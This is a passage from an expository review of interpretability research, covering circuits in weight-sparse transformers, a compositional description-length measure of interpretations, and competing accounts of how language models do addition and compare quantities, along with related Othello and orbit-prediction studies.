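They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. During this search, they froze everything outside the circuit at its average value. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model with equal overall performance on Python code. Removing only the circuit badly damaged the network's performance, so the network depends on it.

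A Python string can open with a single or double quotation mark and must close with the same kind. The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the closing mark. The main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find this circuit without already knowing the task.

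Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. This explanation makes two predictions. Extra opening brackets in a comment before the list should make the model close too many, and a very long list should dilute the average and make it close too few. Both happened in the complete model, and the long-list failure also appeared in ordinary models of similar ability. (Huang and colleagues' bracket program also uses averages, but its start marker lets it correct for length.)

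These predictions are good evidence for the explanation because they could have failed. They also show that a short circuit doesn't have to be a general algorithm, since averaging is a heuristic that works on ordinary lists. A small circuit can also be hard to find. The channels in the simplified bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues left out other components with 1,217 more connections.

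Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the model worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the model better, but the description gets longer because it has to record where those weights are. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, recording each position takes about 11 bits. Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones.

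They have therefore tried to connect a sparse model to an ordinary one by training the sparse model alongside *bridges*, which translate between the two models' activations at each layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. This suggests that the two models represent this information in corresponding ways, but the results are preliminary and cover two simple behaviours.

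*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work by trying to explain single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually, and that this is not true of ordinary models. Training can therefore produce networks whose parts are easier to understand, but the result doesn't establish that ordinary training does so.

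### Compression that preserves composition

Autoencoders, VPD and sparse training each use a different measure of simplicity. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common measure. It represents a model as a diagram of connected boxes and keeps the wiring separate from the function each box computes. An interpretation must explain the boxes so that their explanations, connected by the same wiring, explain the whole model.

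Gauderis and colleagues measure an interpretation with a two-part code, the length of the explanation plus the residual. Since researchers have the exact network rather than just noisy data, they first fix the largest acceptable error, $\varepsilon$, and then look for the shortest explanation within it. This limit applies to each box separately. A reader must be able to rebuild each box's function to within $\varepsilon$ from the explanation alone, so "this box computes a mathematical function" isn't enough.

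*Compressive refinement* shortens an explanation by replacing a box with a diagram of simpler boxes that computes the same function. For example, a single box that adds two eight-digit binary numbers needs a table of 65,536 answers with nine digits each, or about 590,000 bits. Eight copies of a box that adds two digits and a carry can compute the same sum. The small box has eight possible inputs and two output digits, so its table takes 16 bits, and the code includes that table only once. Connecting the eight copies takes 24 wires at about five bits each, or about 120 bits.

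Simpler boxes can still be harder for people to understand. Gauderis and colleagues therefore also count the bits needed to explain the boxes in human terms. Under their *parsimony criterion*, a refinement is an improvement only if it saves at least as many bits in describing the model as it adds in explaining the boxes. The criterion follows directly from their definition, but nobody has an objective way to measure how many bits an explanation needs.

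Gauderis and colleagues prove that every compressive refinement meets the criterion if the code ranks models by how easily people understand them. But designing such a code requires already knowing which models people find easier to understand, so the theorem doesn't support the readability claim. They accept this, and say that if the claim is false for some model, compression with such a code will fail on that model.

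The argument that the wiring will stay manageable relies on a theorem that any efficiently computable function splits into polynomially many functions of a few variables each. A polynomial number can still be enormous. The theorem also concerns what networks can approximate, so it doesn't show that a trained network is organised this way or that anyone could find the split.

Gauderis and colleagues also state that rebuilding every box necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole model. This is true if each box is exact, but if each may be off by $\varepsilon$, the errors can build up, as they did when Bushnaq and colleagues inserted four transcoders at once. Even with a limit on the error of each box, researchers therefore still have to test the assembled version against the network.

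## Whether language models use one algorithm or many heuristics

Addition is a fair test of the claim that language models use one algorithm, because its exact rule can be written in three characters of Python (`a+b`). If the claim holds for addition, a language model that adds well should contain one compact procedure that works for every pair of numbers. Researchers who looked for this procedure have variously described what they found as a collection of heuristics, a rotation and a pair of parallel estimates.

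### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used bare prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300. Each number is a single token, so the model has to produce the whole answer in one step. Llama3-8B, their main subject, gets 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications right.

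Pasting activations from one prompt into another showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position. MLPs in the second half of the model then produce the answer at that position. About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, roughly 1.5% of each layer, are enough to produce it.

They then compared each neuron's activity with a list of simple rules. A rule might cover prompts whose answer is between 150 and 180, whose first number is even, or whose two numbers are equal. If a rule covers 1,000 prompts, a neuron matches it when at least 600 of them are among the 1,000 prompts that activate the neuron most strongly. For rules about the answer, matching also depends on how much the neuron pushes the model towards the correct answer. Of the 3,200 neurons for each operation, 91% matched at least one rule.

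Silencing all the neurons that matched one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other prompts fell less. For a single prompt, silencing neurons whose rules apply to it harmed performance far more than silencing the same number of other neurons. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that each rule slightly raises the scores of many answers, and the model picks the right answer because the rules together raise its score the most.

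They report that the circuit accounts for 96% of Llama3-8B's performance. This figure compares the correct answer's score with the highest score of any answer, so a circuit could score highly on this measure and still rate a wrong answer slightly above the correct one. The figure also applies to the circuit with its MLPs intact, not to the list of rules. The researchers tested the rules by removing neurons but never ran the rules in the neurons' place, a harder test that Nanda and colleagues' formulas passed in a small network. It is therefore unknown how much of the model's behaviour the rules would fail to reproduce.

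The rules also don't explain where neurons get their information about the answer. A neuron that responds when the answer is between 150 and 180 must already receive some. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) applied the same classification to a set of important addition neurons in Llama-3-8B, and almost four in five of the labels concerned the answer rather than the two numbers being added.

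### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and described each number $a$ by nine quantities:

$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

The first quantity gives a position on a line and each value of $T$ gives a position on a circle, so combining the line with any one circle gives a helix.

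To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they ran it on one sum and replaced the activations for the first number with those of a different number, reconstructed from the nine quantities. This raised the score of the new correct answer by up to 7.21. Using the new number's actual activations raised it by 8.34, and using a reconstruction from a nine-term polynomial raised it by only 3.09. The helix therefore captures most of what the model needs for addition. On three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, a general-purpose summary of the same size did better, so the helix leaves out something about numbers that those tasks use.

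Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, as the small networks trained on modular addition do. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two helices to the last position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for the sum, and later layers convert that into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted formulas based on the helix to the inputs of 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total. Replacing the real inputs with the formulas' outputs preserved about 75% of the performance.

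But they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suppose the model uses trigonometric identities, but it could instead look up the answer in a table and write it in helix form. The evidence that models store numbers on a helix is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they add by rotating it. The helix for the sum also had less influence on the answer in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

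### One sum in three accounts

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a third account in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Its researchers replaced a model's MLPs with transcoders and drew attribution graphs for individual prompts. For 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has two main paths. One combines "about 36" with "about 60" and arrives at "about 92". The other uses only the last digits, and contains an entry for 6 + 9 that leads to "ends in 5". Together they give 95. (When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude described carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school.)

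Each path is a heuristic, but together they can give an exact answer. If the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, the nearest candidates are 95, which is 3 away, and 85, which is 7 away. As long as the estimate is never off by more than 4, choosing the nearest number with the right last digit always gives the correct sum. A graph for one prompt can't show whether the estimate is always within 4.

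On the helix, the same sum becomes four additions, each of which wraps round at a different number:

| Circle | 36 | 59 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

On the circle of ten, 36 sits at 216° and 59 at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is the same point as 180°, the position of 5. This circle carries the same information as the last-digit path. The circle of 100 could give the full answer, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so with a little noise it gives only an estimate, as the other path does.

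In the bag of heuristics, one neuron might raise the scores of all answers from 70 to 100, another those of answers that end in 5, and a third those of answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two neurons both raise the scores of 75, 85 and 95, but the third raises only 95 among these. Answers that end in 5 share a point on the circle of ten, and answers from 70 to 100 roughly form an arc of the circle of 100.

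The accounts largely describe the same kind of computation at different levels. The helix describes how the model stores numbers, the rules describe what single neurons respond to, and the attribution graph describes which steps feed into which. They don't agree completely, because Nikankin and colleagues argue that the circles are only part of a more complex mechanism. Their rules include remainders after division by 3, 7 and 11, which match none of the four circles.

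The accounts also differ over how a model gets 5 as the last digit of 6 + 9. Rotation uses one formula for every pair of digits, while a lookup table stores each answer separately. The difference in description length is small, because a table of the last digits of all 100 sums of two digits takes about 330 bits. The method taught in schools also relies on a memorised table. Either version would support the claim that the model uses an algorithm if the rest of the procedure worked for every pair of numbers.

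### One mechanism for several tasks

A model with a general method for addition should also use it when the question doesn't look like a sum. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months on a circle of twelve and could have added there.

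The researchers traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. The neurons fall into separate groups, one for each circle, and the model uses the same neurons for ordinary sums and for calculations with days and months. This connects the helix with the neurons more directly than the earlier studies did, because it shows groups of neurons adding on particular circles. The circles of 2, 5 and 10 determine only the last digit, so they can't distinguish 4 from 14. The model has to get the tens digit from something else, such as the circle of 100.

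*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by the researchers' company, Goodfire, reports that the researchers had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size before changing the positions on them changed the month the model named. Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete". It suggests that the model reuses the mechanism because it must spread a limited number of weights across many tasks. This is a compression argument, but the experiments don't test why training produced the mechanism.

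Anthropic found similar reuse in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The feature for 6 + 9 was active in tables of astronomical measurements and in citations of academic journals. One citation was to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume came out in 1960, so the model had to add 36 to 1959 to predict the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

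Naganna and colleagues compared how Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models handle sums written as symbols, Python code and word problems. For each format, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer. The overlap between formats was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Performance on addition and subtraction was nearly unchanged when they kept enough of the shared neurons and froze the other late neurons at their average activity. Removing the shared neurons destroyed performance.

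Naganna and colleagues also looked at arithmetic problems that Llama-3-8B solved in one format and got wrong in another. Copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of additions and subtractions, and 80% to 85% of multiplications. They conclude that the failures come from different activity in a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits. However, both runs involved the same two numbers, and neurons this late in the model largely encode the answer, so copying their activity may just insert the right answer, whatever went wrong earlier.

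The neurons' roles varied more between formats than their locations did. On average, only 31% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same kinds of rule in all three formats, although there was usually some overlap. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on multiplication also varied, from 97% for problems written in code to 75% for symbols and 65% for word problems. A shared mechanism for producing answers is therefore not enough for reliable arithmetic, because the rest of the model has to supply it with the right inputs.

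### Comparing quantities

Heuristics make a more testable prediction when two of them point to different answers. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the numbers and $s_1$ and $s_2$ the sizes of their units, the exact rule is to choose the first quantity when

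$$(\log r_1 - \log r_2) + (\log s_1 - \log s_2) > 0$$

Using base-10 logarithms, the first bracket is about 1.96, because 110 is a bigger number than 1.2, and the second is −2, because a centimetre is a smaller unit than a metre. The total is about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger than 110 cm.

They tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion weights. Accuracy was high when the total was far from zero and dropped sharply near it. They then tried to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one answer when comparing metric lengths. The exact total explained 69% of the variation, while two cruder cues, which number is bigger and which unit is bigger, explained 82%. Among close comparisons, where the total was within 0.2 of zero, the exact total explained 2% and the crude cues 76%.

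The 2% is partly a result of the design, since the total hardly varies among close comparisons. The 76% is more informative. In a close comparison between different metric units, the bigger number always comes with the smaller unit, so the model must consistently favour one of the two cues. A model that converted both lengths accurately to the same unit wouldn't make this systematic error.

Sasaki and colleagues also altered the activations that represent the difference in numbers and the difference in units, and the answers shifted as expected. This is weaker evidence for heuristics, because the exact rule adds the same two differences, so changing them would shift its answers in the same direction. The results suggest that the model uses something close to the right formula but weights its inputs too coarsely.

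### Othello and orbits

Other researchers have asked whether a network trained only to predict sequences learns the rules that produce them. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the earlier moves. In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two colleagues analysed the network in 2024 and concluded that it uses many separate rules, each for a small part of the board.

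A list of local rules can be completely correct in this setting. If each rule covers one empty square, one of eight directions and one number of trapped discs, there are 960 rules, leaving out the four central squares, which are never empty. At about 12 bits each, the rules take about 11,500 bits, and together they identify every legal move in any position. The network also has to compute the position from the moves, which takes more rules. Nikankin and colleagues also accept that heuristics are enough to predict legal moves reliably, but they doubt that any heuristic for arithmetic covers every possible result.

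In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted positions accurately. To test what it had learned, they then trained it further to output the force on each planet. A program that searches for short formulas could not recover Newton's law of gravitation from the forces the network predicted, and the formula it found changed with the sample of solar systems. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had learned heuristics specific to its original task.

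The experiment is good evidence that the network didn't rely on Newton's law in a form it could reuse. But a network could predict orbits with a short, general method that never calculates a force, because a single planet follows an ellipse and Kepler's laws determine its speed at each point. The changing formulas are evidence against a stable notion of force in the network, but not against every short algorithm. Further training on a few examples might also fail to reveal something the network does contain.

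Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello. When they trained a network further to reconstruct the board, it sometimes got discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. The network seemed to have kept only the information useful for predicting the next move, which makes sense if that was all its original training rewarded.

### How long the list is and where it should fail

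A collection of heuristics can still be a large compression. Suppose each of the 3,200 addition neurons that Nikankin and colleagues studied follows one rule, and that the rule and its strength take 20 bits. The list of rules then takes 64,000 bits. The same neurons have about 39 million weights, which take roughly 630 million bits at 16 bits each, and a table of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 300 takes about 840,000 bits. The list is much shorter than either, but more than a thousand times longer than the Python rule. If the list reproduced the neurons' behaviour well enough, it would support the compression claim, but not the claim that the network computes one simple algorithm.

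The list of rules could also explain good performance on new sums. A rule about answers between 150 and 180 applies to thousands of pairs of numbers, including many that never appeared in training. If the model relies on such rules, it should fail outside the range they cover, whereas a general algorithm should keep working.

The arithmetic studies don't test this directly. Nikankin and colleagues use numbers up to 300, Kantamneni and Tegmark use numbers up to 99, and both use only single-token numbers. Llama 3 splits numbers above 999 into several tokens, so a rule for single-token numbers can't apply to them unchanged. Kantamneni and Tegmark found more errors on larger numbers even below 100, but this doesn't distinguish between the accounts, because a noisy rotation might also do worse on numbers that are rarer in training.

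Tests on other tasks are more direct. Gao and colleagues' bracket-closing model failed on very long lists, and Huang and colleagues' transformers failed on binary sums longer than those in training. These results fit the prediction, but a model that applies a general rule can also fail on longer inputs because of how it represents positions.

Nikankin and colleagues also examined errors within the range. They compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer. So the errors seem to come from imprecise rules rather than missing ones.

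They found no sign that a general algorithm replaces the heuristics during training. In Pythia-6.9B, the final heuristics appeared gradually between 23,000 and 143,000 training steps and accounted for most of the circuit's performance throughout. But Pythia-6.9B gets only 30% of these additions right even at the end of training. A switch like the one in grokking might happen only in models that master addition, so this result is weak evidence about models that add almost perfectly.

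These findings all come from fairly small or older models. Claude 3.5 Haiku is the only commercial one, and Anthropic's evidence consists mainly of graphs for individual prompts. No one appears to have published a comparable analysis of the strongest models of 2026. Those models can also write out intermediate steps or run code, which changes what the hypothesis predicts. A model that has learned only the sums of single digits can add numbers of any length if it writes down each digit and carry correctly, so the general algorithm may be in the written steps rather than in any single pass through the network.
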